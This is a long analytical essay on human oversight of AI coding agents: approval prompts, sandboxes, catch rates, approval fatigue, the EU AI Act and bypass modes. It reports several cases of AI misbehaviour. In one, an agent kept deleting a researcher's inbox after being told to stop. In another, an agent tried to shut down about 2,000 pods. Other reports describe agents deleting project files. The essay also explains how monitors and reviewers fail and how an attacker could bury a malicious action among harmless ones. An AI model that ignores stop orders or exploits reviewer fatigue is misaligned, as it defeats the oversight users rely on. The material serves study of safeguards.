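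Attackers have a strong incentive to notice what makes people stop, so a change like this is informative. But Microsoft is guessing at the reason, and its other explanation, that the attackers preferred a Windows feature few people know, would explain the change just as well. If the warning did work, that may be partly because most of those people rarely pasted anything into a terminal and had never seen the warning before.

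The warning is of little use to a developer who works with an agent, because it depends on the number of lines pasted rather than what they do. It appears for a harmless block of setup commands but not for `DROP TABLE legacy_orders;`. A developer who pastes such blocks all day will soon get used to it. A useful warning would have to appear rarely and say something specific, such as that the command will delete a table from the live shop.

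## Does the risk fall, or does it move to the user?

A harmful command can do more damage when a person runs it than when the agent does, because an agent often works under limits that don't apply to its user. Suppose a sandbox lets the web shop's coding agent reach only the test database. If the agent runs `DROP TABLE legacy_orders;`, the shop loses only a test table, but if it prints the command and the developer pastes it into a terminal connected to the live database, the shop loses real orders.

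### Limits that apply only to the agent

According to Anthropic, the sandbox in Claude Code covers the commands that the agent runs. Commands that the user types into Claude Code after an exclamation mark usually run outside the sandbox. In the strictest sandbox setting, the agent can't retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, but in most sessions the user can still run it there by typing it. Earlier versions of this setting also sandboxed the commands that users typed, so Anthropic chose to treat the agent and the user differently.

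Someone who runs a command personally also skips the automated reviewer. A product can still apply other checks. Cursor's *Shell Mode* documentation describes a rival tool that checks each command the user types against the user's permissions and the team's settings before running it. But no such tool can check a command that the user pastes into a separate terminal window.

The record of what happened can also be less complete. Claude Code now responds to the output of commands typed after the exclamation mark, so these stay part of the session. If the developer uses a separate terminal, the agent receives only what the developer reports back. The terminal may keep its own history, but it would show a developer deleting a table, with no sign that an agent wrote the command.

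In many setups, though, handing a command to the user removes little protection. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on native Windows. If a required program is missing, Claude Code normally runs commands without the sandbox. Unsandboxed commands from the agent can generally reach the same files as commands the user runs.

Approving a prompt can also let a command run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside, and in Manual mode the only visible difference may be the word "unsandboxed" in the prompt's title. If the developer clicks yes, the command gets the same access as one they had pasted themselves.

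Sometimes the agent has more access than the person. The Replit agent, for example, could write to live data. If a company gives an agent this kind of access but limits its developers to test data, handing the command to a developer reduces the possible damage.

### How much extra damage cancels out the check?

A simple model can weigh the user's check against the user's wider access. Take a step that would cause harm. Write *L*ₐ for the damage if the agent runs it, *L*ᵤ for the damage if the user runs it, and *c* for the chance that the user catches it. An agent that acts without asking anyone causes damage of *L*ₐ. If the user has to run the step, the expected damage is (1 − *c*) × *L*ᵤ. User execution therefore does less harm than an unguarded agent only if

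(1 − *c*) × *L*ᵤ < *L*ₐ

Dividing both sides by (1 − *c*) × *L*ₐ shows that user execution reduces the risk only if *L*ᵤ / *L*ₐ is less than 1 / (1 − *c*). Nobody has measured *c* for commands that people run themselves, so the catch rates below come from approval prompts and are only illustrative.

| Catch rate | Where it comes from | User execution does more harm once *L*ᵤ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
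| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 1.05 × *L*ₐ |
| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | 1.16 × *L*ₐ |
| 59.6% | Yan's every-action group | 2.48 × *L*ₐ |

If users catch 13.6 percent of harmful commands, handing commands to them increases the expected damage when their wider access makes each mistake more than about 16 percent worse. If they catch 59.6 percent, each mistake has to be about 2.5 times as damaging. In the web shop, restoring a test table might take half an hour, while reconstructing real orders might take two working days, or 32 times as long. The developer would then have to catch about 97 percent of harmful commands to keep the expected damage as low as if the agent ran them in its sandbox without asking.

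Handing a step to the user is harder to justify when the alternative is an approval prompt, which combines a human check with the agent's limits. The prompt's expected damage is (1 − *c*) × *L*ₐ, assuming the approved command stays in the sandbox. If people catch the same share of harmful steps either way, user execution is worse whenever *L*ᵤ exceeds *L*ₐ. If pasting raised the catch rate from 13.6 to 20 percent, an *L*ᵤ 8 percent larger than *L*ₐ would cancel the benefit.

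The model changes again if an automated reviewer has already blocked the step. A step that stays blocked does no damage, so running it by hand can only add risk. The user may still have a good reason to run it, since reviewers also block useful work.

Even when people spot nothing wrong, they sometimes don't run the command because they get interrupted, forget or decide the task isn't worth the trouble. If *s* is the chance of this, the expected damage from user execution falls to (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*) × *L*ᵤ. With *s* at 10 percent and *c* at 13.6 percent, user execution has the lower expected damage until *L*ᵤ is 29 percent higher than the damage from agent execution, instead of 16 percent.

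This gain means that some useful work doesn't get done. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful and the user would catch 13.6 percent of the harmful ones. Leaving a random command undone is then worthwhile only if the damage from a harmful command is more than about 1,160 times the benefit of a harmless one. That could be true of commands on a live payment system, but it is very unlikely for commands that tidy a folder of test files.

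A single catch rate for all harmful steps may make user execution look worse than it is. Players of the scalex.dev game caught obviously destructive commands more often than subtler ones, and developers told Salerno and colleagues that they look harder at deletions. If people catch the most damaging steps most often, the share of damage they prevent is higher than the average catch rate. But the average overstates how well their checks protect against commands like `make clean`, which can do serious damage without looking dangerous.

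### Benefits that need no checking

Having the user run a command can make a system safer even if the user never reads it. This is clearest when the command needs a secret that the agent never receives. Anthropic warns that a hijacked agent without network limits could send out a user's SSH keys, files that let their holder log in to other computers. If the user performs the one step that needs a key, and the agent has no access to the key, a hijacked agent can't leak it.

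The law also requires human involvement in some decisions. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for example, requires a human to make the final decision in federal agency decisions that are likely to have a high impact. If an AI agent prepares such a decision and leaves the final step to a person, the agency stays within that rule. Regulators may still ask what the person contributed. According to guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, a company can't turn an automated decision into a human one under European data protection law by having someone rubber-stamp it.

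Handing steps back also slows an agent down, which gives people time to notice that something has gone wrong. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and kept going when told to stop. If she had needed to paste each deletion herself, she could have stopped the deletions by doing nothing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a related point from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that agents' failures are distinctively risky because people have fewer opportunities to intervene.

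The delay helps only when the damage builds up over many steps. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computer cluster runs its programs, and the automated reviewer caught it. A person wouldn't get through 2,000 separate shutdowns by accident, but could shut down the same processes by pasting one short command with a loop in it.

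Finally, the user may never carry out the step. A developer who never gets around to running `DROP TABLE legacy_orders;` prevents the loss as effectively as one who checks which database it would affect. This accidental protection is missing when an agent runs its own commands.

### Who gets the blame?

If the developer runs the command and the orders disappear, colleagues will probably ask why the developer didn't look first. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people who work with automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish compares these people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the blame they take protects the technology and the people who designed it.

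One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from elsewhere. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Clogged filters had helped start the accident, and managers had ignored trouble with them for weeks. But within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

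Elish acknowledges that the operators made a mistake, but objects to an account that leaves out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. A developer who approves `make clean` is in a similar position, because the prompt doesn't show that a colleague added the merchants' photos to the list of folders to delete.

In other cases the comparison is weaker. Elish's term applies to people with limited control, but a developer who pastes a command has complete control over whether it runs. Someone with a terminal open could have found out in a few seconds which database it was connected to. How much blame the developer deserves then depends on whether they had any reason to check this particular command out of the hundreds the agent had handed over.

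A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how quickly the people at the end of a process can be blamed. Police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had misidentified him. Representatives of all three companies behind the system immediately blamed the police officers for their investigation. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, also blamed the officers. The chief criticized their "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline.

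Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues from this case that the vendors and the chief bore more of the responsibility because they chose to put such an unreliable system into use. The officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but they had no say in that choice.

The risk can also move past the user to people who never saw a prompt, even if the user gets the blame. In Detroit, the officers faced discipline, but an innocent man spent time under arrest. If the web shop's photos vanish, the developer may get a reprimand, while the merchants lose their pictures and perhaps some sales.

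### Human oversight as cover for a bad system

Green also examines 41 policy documents on how governments should use algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that people have discretion to overrule the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green finds little evidence that people can provide the protection these policies assume. People tend to defer to automated advice, and when they overrule it, they often make the result worse. For example, judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead.

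Green argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work can do harm, because it reassures people that a flawed system is safe to use. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, despite concerns about errors and bias, on the condition that they used their own discretion. That condition reassured the court but didn't make the score more accurate. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a decision, and needs to be accurate if it does.

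The expected-harm model has so far assumed that the agent proposes the same number of harmful steps whether or not a person checks them. But a company might release a less reliable agent because it expects users to catch the mistakes. If users catch 13.6 percent of harmful steps, and a step does the same damage whoever runs it, their checks no longer reduce total harm once the agent proposes 16 percent more harmful steps. Users may not notice, since Yan's participants felt highly in control even in the group that blocked the least.

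Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, apply Green's critique to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, because a company can advertise a human's presence without saying what that person does or achieves. A company can also have a legal reason to include someone. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding even a fairly passive human may take a system outside that rule. Wilson and colleagues advise readers who see the phrase to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

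Adding a person doesn't automatically improve a system. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and where the AI was already better than the person, adding the person made the results worse. This finding counts less against approval prompts than it might seem to, because a user at a prompt can usually only allow or refuse, while in many decision tasks a person can replace a right answer with a wrong one. A poor reviewer at a prompt wastes time and blocks useful steps, but the command that runs is no more dangerous than it would have been without the prompt. This safeguard is missing when users run the command themselves, because they can edit it or run it in the wrong place.

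Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They consider the evidence mixed, citing cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and ask what successful operators need. They answer that the person must have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation, be able to control their own actions and attention, and want to reduce the risk. The first condition isn't met if the stop button doesn't work, nor is the third if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.

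Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions are enough to make someone morally responsible. If they are right, blame and effective oversight depend on largely the same conditions. An employer who wants to hold a developer responsible for a bad command must first give that developer the means to catch it, and an employer who demands 200 approvals an hour has a weaker case for blaming the developer.

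It is hard to decide how much someone must know to be responsible for a step they run. The developer who ran `make clean` didn't know about the photos but could have opened `Makefile` and found out. If we count what people could have found out, the developer was responsible. Counting only what they actually knew would excuse almost everyone who skips a check from responsibility for what they miss, which seems too lenient. It would be fairer to consider how much effort the check needed and whether anything suggested that this command was worth checking.

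Green disagrees with Sterz and colleagues less than it first appears. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, and doesn't want algorithms to run without people. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to show by experiment that people can oversee it, publish its case and get democratic approval. Green also argues that even perfect oversight can't justify a system that is unjust when it works as intended, such as one for mass surveillance.

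That last argument is weak against an agent that tidies databases. The argument about responsibility applies to some users more than others. A freelancer who chooses an agent, sets its permissions and benefits from the time it saves has accepted much of the risk. An employee whose manager requires the agent and sets the deadlines is more like the officers in Detroit.

### What EU law will require

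Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses some of these problems by requiring that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the text calls automation bias.

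These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under them, but one that deletes old tables from a web shop's database probably wouldn't.

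Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since Skitka's students did no better when told they must verify every instruction. The bias also comes partly from the system's design and the context in which people use it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address either. For example, a provider can warn about automation bias in the manual, but the employer decides how many requests each person must answer per hour.

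For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each independently caught 13.6 percent of errors, together they would catch 25 percent, and at 59.6 percent each they would catch 84 percent. Real pairs may do worse if each person relies on the other, and a second crew member made no reliable difference in Skitka's experiment. The Act lets EU or national law waive the rule where it would be disproportionate for policing or border control, so it might not apply to a case like the one in Detroit.

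Much will depend on how regulators decide whether oversight is effective. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether the oversight works. A checklist is simple to apply, but a company could satisfy one by showing that its product has a stop button and a warning about automation bias. Seeded tests would measure how many bad outputs its reviewers stop, much as Green proposes for government agencies. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a regulator would still have to decide whether catching, say, 60 percent of errors is good enough for hiring or credit scoring.

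## What do the interruptions cost, and how many are worth it?

A check is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents justifies the time it takes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the figures needed to judge this, from OpenAI's use of its coding agent, Codex (not the older model of the same name in Perry and colleagues' experiment). In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 reached outside it, and in manual mode each would have stopped the agent until the user answered. OpenAI sent them to an automated reviewer instead, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

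### The price of a click

People in Yan's every-action group averaged 7.9 seconds per decision. At that pace, 720 prompts would take about 95 minutes, or 13.5 minutes for each of the seven steps that OpenAI's reviewer refused. The decision time and the number of prompts come from very different settings, since Yan's participants read plain English, while OpenAI's staff would have been reading commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their ratios depend on the type of work and how the sandbox is set up.

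The 13.5 minutes also depends on the user catching all seven. At the 59.6 percent catch rate of Yan's every-action group, the user would catch about four, or one every 23 minutes. At the 13.6 percent rate of Anthropic's testers, the user would catch about one in the whole 95 minutes, although people who catch that little probably spend less than eight seconds on a prompt. All of these figures hold only if the seven refusals were correct and the automated reviewer missed nothing.

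More careful checking would cost far more:

| Pace | Time per decision | Time for 720 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Yan's every-action group | 7.9 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| Yan's auto-review group | 12.0 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| Hossain and colleagues' reviewers with the full log | 38.6 seconds | 7.7 hours |

Cutting the number of prompts reduces the time spent on them by a smaller proportion. Yan's auto-review group answered 44 percent fewer prompts than the every-action group but spent 16 percent less time on them. Most of the remaining prompts were for overreach, and these probably took more thought than the routine requests that the AI model had removed.

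Whether 95 minutes is a lot depends on how long an agent takes to perform 10,000 actions. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected records of 43 developers' everyday work with Claude Code and Codex over about eight months. The agents made 432,510 tool calls, or about 10,000 per developer. If those calls had triggered prompts at OpenAI's rate, the average developer would have spent about 95 minutes on those prompts over several months. But the prompts would have been spread unevenly across sessions. Half of the sessions had 25 tool calls or fewer, which would mean about two prompts or fewer, while the busiest 1 percent had at least 1,438 calls, which would mean more than 100 prompts.

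### Waiting and lost concentration

Clicking is probably the smallest part of the time an interruption takes. If an agent sits idle for one minute at each of 720 prompts, it loses 12 hours. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports on 35,037 coding-agent sessions in everyday use. In the median session, the agent worked 20 percent of the time, and most of the pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. Approval prompts caused only some of these pauses, which also include waits for new instructions and overnight breaks.

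Waiting for an agent delays developers little if they have something else to do, but switching tasks is itself disruptive. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) observed 16 people making small web tools or videos with an agent. With the ordinary interface, the median wait for the agent was 76 seconds, and participants spent 35 percent of their waiting time in other browser tabs. Six described having to break off whatever they had switched to in case the agent had stalled or needed them. One said, "your vigilance is everywhere". Participants were waiting for the agent to finish, not to approve something, but a user whose agent might stop for approval at any moment also has to keep checking back.

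Regaining concentration can take much longer than answering a prompt. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security tasks. Not every prompt would cause such a delay, because a developer who is already watching the agent has little concentration to lose. But if only one in 20 of the 720 prompts required ten minutes of recovery, the total would be six hours, nearly four times as long as the clicking.

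### Does removing the prompts raise output?

Anthropic reports that, among its Teams and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). It doesn't say whether it compared them with other people or with their own earlier output.

Time saved on clicking can hardly explain a 25 percent gain in output. For saved time alone to produce that gain, a developer must previously have spent a fifth of the working week on prompts. In a 40-hour week that is eight hours, or about 730 prompts a day at 7.9 seconds each, whereas Anthropic describes the usual number as "dozens or hundreds". If auto mode does cause the gain, most of it must come from agents that keep working unattended, or from developers who can concentrate on something else.

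But the people who adopt auto mode may have been more productive to begin with. When Anthropic published the figure, users had to turn the mode on themselves, and those who did may have been more experienced or had long, well-tested tasks that suit an unattended agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an Anthropic finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often and also interrupt their agents more often. Experience could therefore lead to both auto mode and more pull requests without either causing the other.

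Such differences were large in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI coding tools among 802 developers at a software company. Before they adopted the tools, early adopters were already producing more pull requests than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations. The researchers therefore compared each developer with their own past, but their estimates of the gain from adoption still ranged from about 14 to 42 percent, depending on the statistical method. Anthropic could get a better estimate of auto mode's effect from its August change of default, which moved many people to auto mode who had never chosen it.

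### When code arrives faster than people can review it

A colleague normally has to review a pull request before it becomes part of the project, so more output from agents means more work for reviewers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

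The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and to have simply clicked approve on the extra work.

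This didn't produce a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviews may have made up for the missing human ones, or the human comments may never have prevented many such failures. The measures are also crude, because they leave out undiscovered defects. He and his colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

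The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its developers' use of it, but there are signs of similar pressure elsewhere. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 code reviewers, 77.8 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public AI projects from 224 organizations, humans reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes that gap, so it may be due to a few very prolific accounts.

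Code review can't fully replace approval prompts, because it comes after the agent has acted. A reviewer may spot a bad line in a pull request, but by then the agent has run `DROP TABLE legacy_orders;` and deleted the orders. If removing the prompts raises output by 25 percent, it also gives colleagues 25 percent more to review. Those colleagues know less about the task than the developer who started the agent.

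### How often should an agent stop?

Checking every step takes too long, but if an agent makes an early mistake and nobody catches it, the work it does afterwards is wasted. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where to put the checks so that a task takes the least time. They first watched eight people use agents. People usually looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work.

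Their model turns this pattern into a formula. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. Let *q* be the chance that the agent gets a given step right. Once it makes a mistake, all later steps are wrong too. If the times are the same for every step, the expected time to finish the task is

T(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(no error) × T\*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × diagnose + correct + (*j* − *m* + 1) × redo + T\*(*m* − 1)]

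The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. "Confirm" is the time one check takes, "diagnose" the time to inspect one past step, "correct" the time to explain the fix, and "redo" the time the agent needs to repeat one step. T\*(*j*) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task after step *j*. The chance of no error is *q* raised to the power of the number of steps since the last check, so an agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes ten steps without a mistake 35 percent of the time.

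The program places the checks by working backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. For each starting point, it picks the next check that gives the lowest T. Checks should be further apart when each takes longer, and closer together when mistakes are likely or slow to repair. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step if the agent was right 70 percent of the time or less. If the agent was right 99 percent of the time, the best schedule had only the check at the end.

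Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.5 percent less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The extra checks cut the time by about 29 percent when the agent's mistake came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the extra checks. The researchers compared the schedule with more frequent checking only in a simulation, where total time rose if there were too many checks or too few.

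The model has two gaps that matter for dangerous steps. It assumes that the user always recognizes a mistake when checking, and it counts only time, so it treats deleting a database as no worse than any other step the agent has to repeat. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the second gap and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

A rough calculation can include both. Write *L* for the loss from a dangerous step and *t* for the time to answer a prompt, with *p* again the share of prompts that are dangerous and *c* the catch rate. Leaving out false alarms and lost concentration, a prompt is worth its time if

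*p* × *c* × *L* > *t*

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, users catch 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones and each answer takes 7.9 seconds, the prompts save time only if *L* is more than about 16 hours of work. Reconstructing the web shop's live orders might take roughly that long, or two working days, so prompts there take about as much time as they save. If the agent can reach only a test table that takes half an hour to restore, the prompts take about 32 times as much time as they save. With a catch rate of 59.6 percent, the threshold for *L* falls to 3.7 hours.

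### When an extra prompt means fewer catches

That calculation treats the catch rate as fixed, but it may fall as prompts accumulate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires. The chance that this reviewer judges request number *n* correctly is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* requests, then gets two percentage points worse with each one until the rate reaches 20 percent.

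Suppose *C* is 25 and an agent makes 200 requests in a day, ten of them dangerous and scattered at random. A reviewer who sees all 200 catches an average of 38 percent of the dangerous ones, or about four. Now suppose a filter lets most requests through and shows the reviewer only 40, including eight of the dangerous ones. The reviewer catches an average of 94 percent of those eight, or between seven and eight. That is nearly twice as many as without the filter, even though the filter let two dangerous requests through.

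This happens because every request uses up attention that the reviewer may need for a later one. While the reviewer's performance is falling, one more request lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous step by 0.02. If the extra request has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, showing it adds at most 0.001 expected catches. If even one dangerous step is still to come, showing the extra request loses about 20 times as many expected catches as it adds.

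Turan ran a simulation with 125 agent actions, in which an AI model scored the risk of each action and sent the riskier ones to the reviewer who tires. With *C* at 25, the best policy sent 64 percent of actions to the reviewer and let 42 percent of the dangerous actions through, compared with 57 percent when every action was sent. Attackers could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack succeed 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions, while a guard that sent 26 percent still stopped it every time.

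Turan says these results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire, and none of them comes from observing people. The 64 percent also shouldn't be applied to real products, because Turan labeled two thirds of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), in which simulated experts improve as they warm up and then decline. If real users warm up too, showing them very few requests could also make their reviews worse.

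Anthropic's experiment suggests the effect could be real, though with much lower catch rates than Turan assumes. Suppose users catch 17 percent of dangerous steps in their first 50 prompts and 5 percent after that. Over 200 prompts, they would catch an average of 8 percent. A filter that cut the 200 prompts to 50 could therefore let half of the dangerous steps run without a prompt, and users would still catch about as many as before. But if the 5 percent rate is low only because fast clickers reach more prompts, showing people fewer prompts wouldn't make them more careful.

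Wu and colleagues still list the decline in attention over a session as a hypothesis to test. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to see 10, 50 or 200 harmless prompts before the same dangerous one. The results would replace Turan's assumed curve with a measured one, which designers could use to estimate how many prompts a day their users can handle.

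## Do users route around the restrictions?

Developers who see too many prompts can turn some of them off themselves. Many coding agents let users set standing rules that allow or forbid a class of actions in advance, so that no prompt appears. Some also have a bypass mode. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Sixty-two percent had at some time used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

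### How much the rules let through

A standing rule can be narrow and harmless, such as one that lets the agent run `git status`, but many users wrote much broader ones. Five percent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed every command that starts an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so Anthropic considers these rules practically the same as allowing everything. If both percentages refer to all users, which is the natural reading, about 97 percent of the people who wrote a rule had one that permits almost anything. If they refer only to the people who wrote rules, the figure is about half.

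Suppose the web shop's developer gets tired of approving test runs and allows every command that begins with `python`. Weeks later, the agent uses a line of Python to connect to the database and delete `legacy_orders`. The developer might have refused a prompt that read `DROP TABLE legacy_orders;`, but the Python command runs without one. Most of the developers whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed look harder at deletions, which they can't do when no prompt appears.

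OpenAI found the same rule among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that "a sizable minority" allowed all commands beginning with "python", but they give no number. In Codex, such a rule skips the approval step and also lets the command run outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with safeguards off. These people work for a company that builds agents, so ignorance of the risks probably isn't the main explanation.

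Anthropic's other two figures are harder to interpret. The 62 percent includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command and people who haven't seen a prompt in months. The 25 percent is a share of sessions, not people. If a tenth of users always started in bypass mode and each ran three times as many sessions as each of the other users, they would account for the whole 25 percent. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of these sessions ran in an isolated environment, where bypass mode may do little harm.

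The figures also predate August, when auto mode became the default. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user changes to another mode. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to change.

The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code automatically approve every action in about 20 percent of their sessions, and that the share rises with experience. It may rise because approval prompts wear people down, or because people learn which tasks the agent handles well. People who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may also stop using it before they become experienced.

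Some people tighten the restrictions instead. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4 percent refused blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time. Some of their interviewees gave blanket approval but kept certain tools, credentials or sensitive code off-limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but switches out of it for work on live infrastructure and checks each of the agent's actions by hand.

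A user can catch only the steps that reach a prompt, so the catch rates from experiments apply only to those steps. If a quarter of dangerous steps occurred in bypass sessions and users caught 13.6 percent of the rest, they would catch 10.2 percent overall. Broad standing rules would lower the figure further.

### Reports of damaged files

The largest collection of cases is in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). "YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without asking. The researchers gathered 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. They labeled 100 by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. Automatic approval was one of the causes in 80 reports (28 percent).

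That is close to the 25 percent of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but this doesn't show that bypass mode is about as safe as ordinary prompts. The reports cover 13 products, and only 97 of the reports concern Claude Code. Eighty-three describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. The researchers also had no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they couldn't calculate how often either mode leads to damage.

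The reports also aren't a random sample of accidents. Of the 290, 205 came from GitHub issues, where people mostly report faults in a product. Someone whose safeguards failed has good reason to file an issue, but people who turned theirs off may be too embarrassed. That would make automatic approval look rarer among accidents than it is. People also have reason to post when an unattended agent wipes a whole drive, which would bias the sample the other way. We can't tell which bias is larger.

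A prompt might not have helped even in the 80 cases. If each case involved one dangerous step and users had caught 13.6 percent of them, prompts would have stopped about 11. At the 59.6 percent catch rate of Yan's every-action group, prompts would have stopped about 48.

The reports are more useful for showing how people come to remove a safeguard. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. In 41 reports, the sandbox didn't suit the work. It sometimes blocked legitimate tasks, such as running tests or building a program, and the product then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues argue that repeated offers like this push people to disable the sandbox entirely.

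Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover from the harm, 40 percent involved at least some irreversible loss.

### Workarounds before AI agents

Security researchers studied this behavior long before coding agents existed. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed how complying would help or burden them, and what they thought the company stood to gain or lose. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply only up to a point. They called this limited willingness a compliance budget and argued that companies should use it where it matters most.

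A developer with approval fatigue still sees the prompts but reads them less carefully, while one who has run out of this budget finds a way to avoid seeing them. Clicking "don't ask again" saves time from the next request on, and any damage comes later. If the theory is right, other demands, such as constant password changes, could also use up a developer's patience for prompts. But 17 interviews can't show where the limit is, and none of them were about AI agents.

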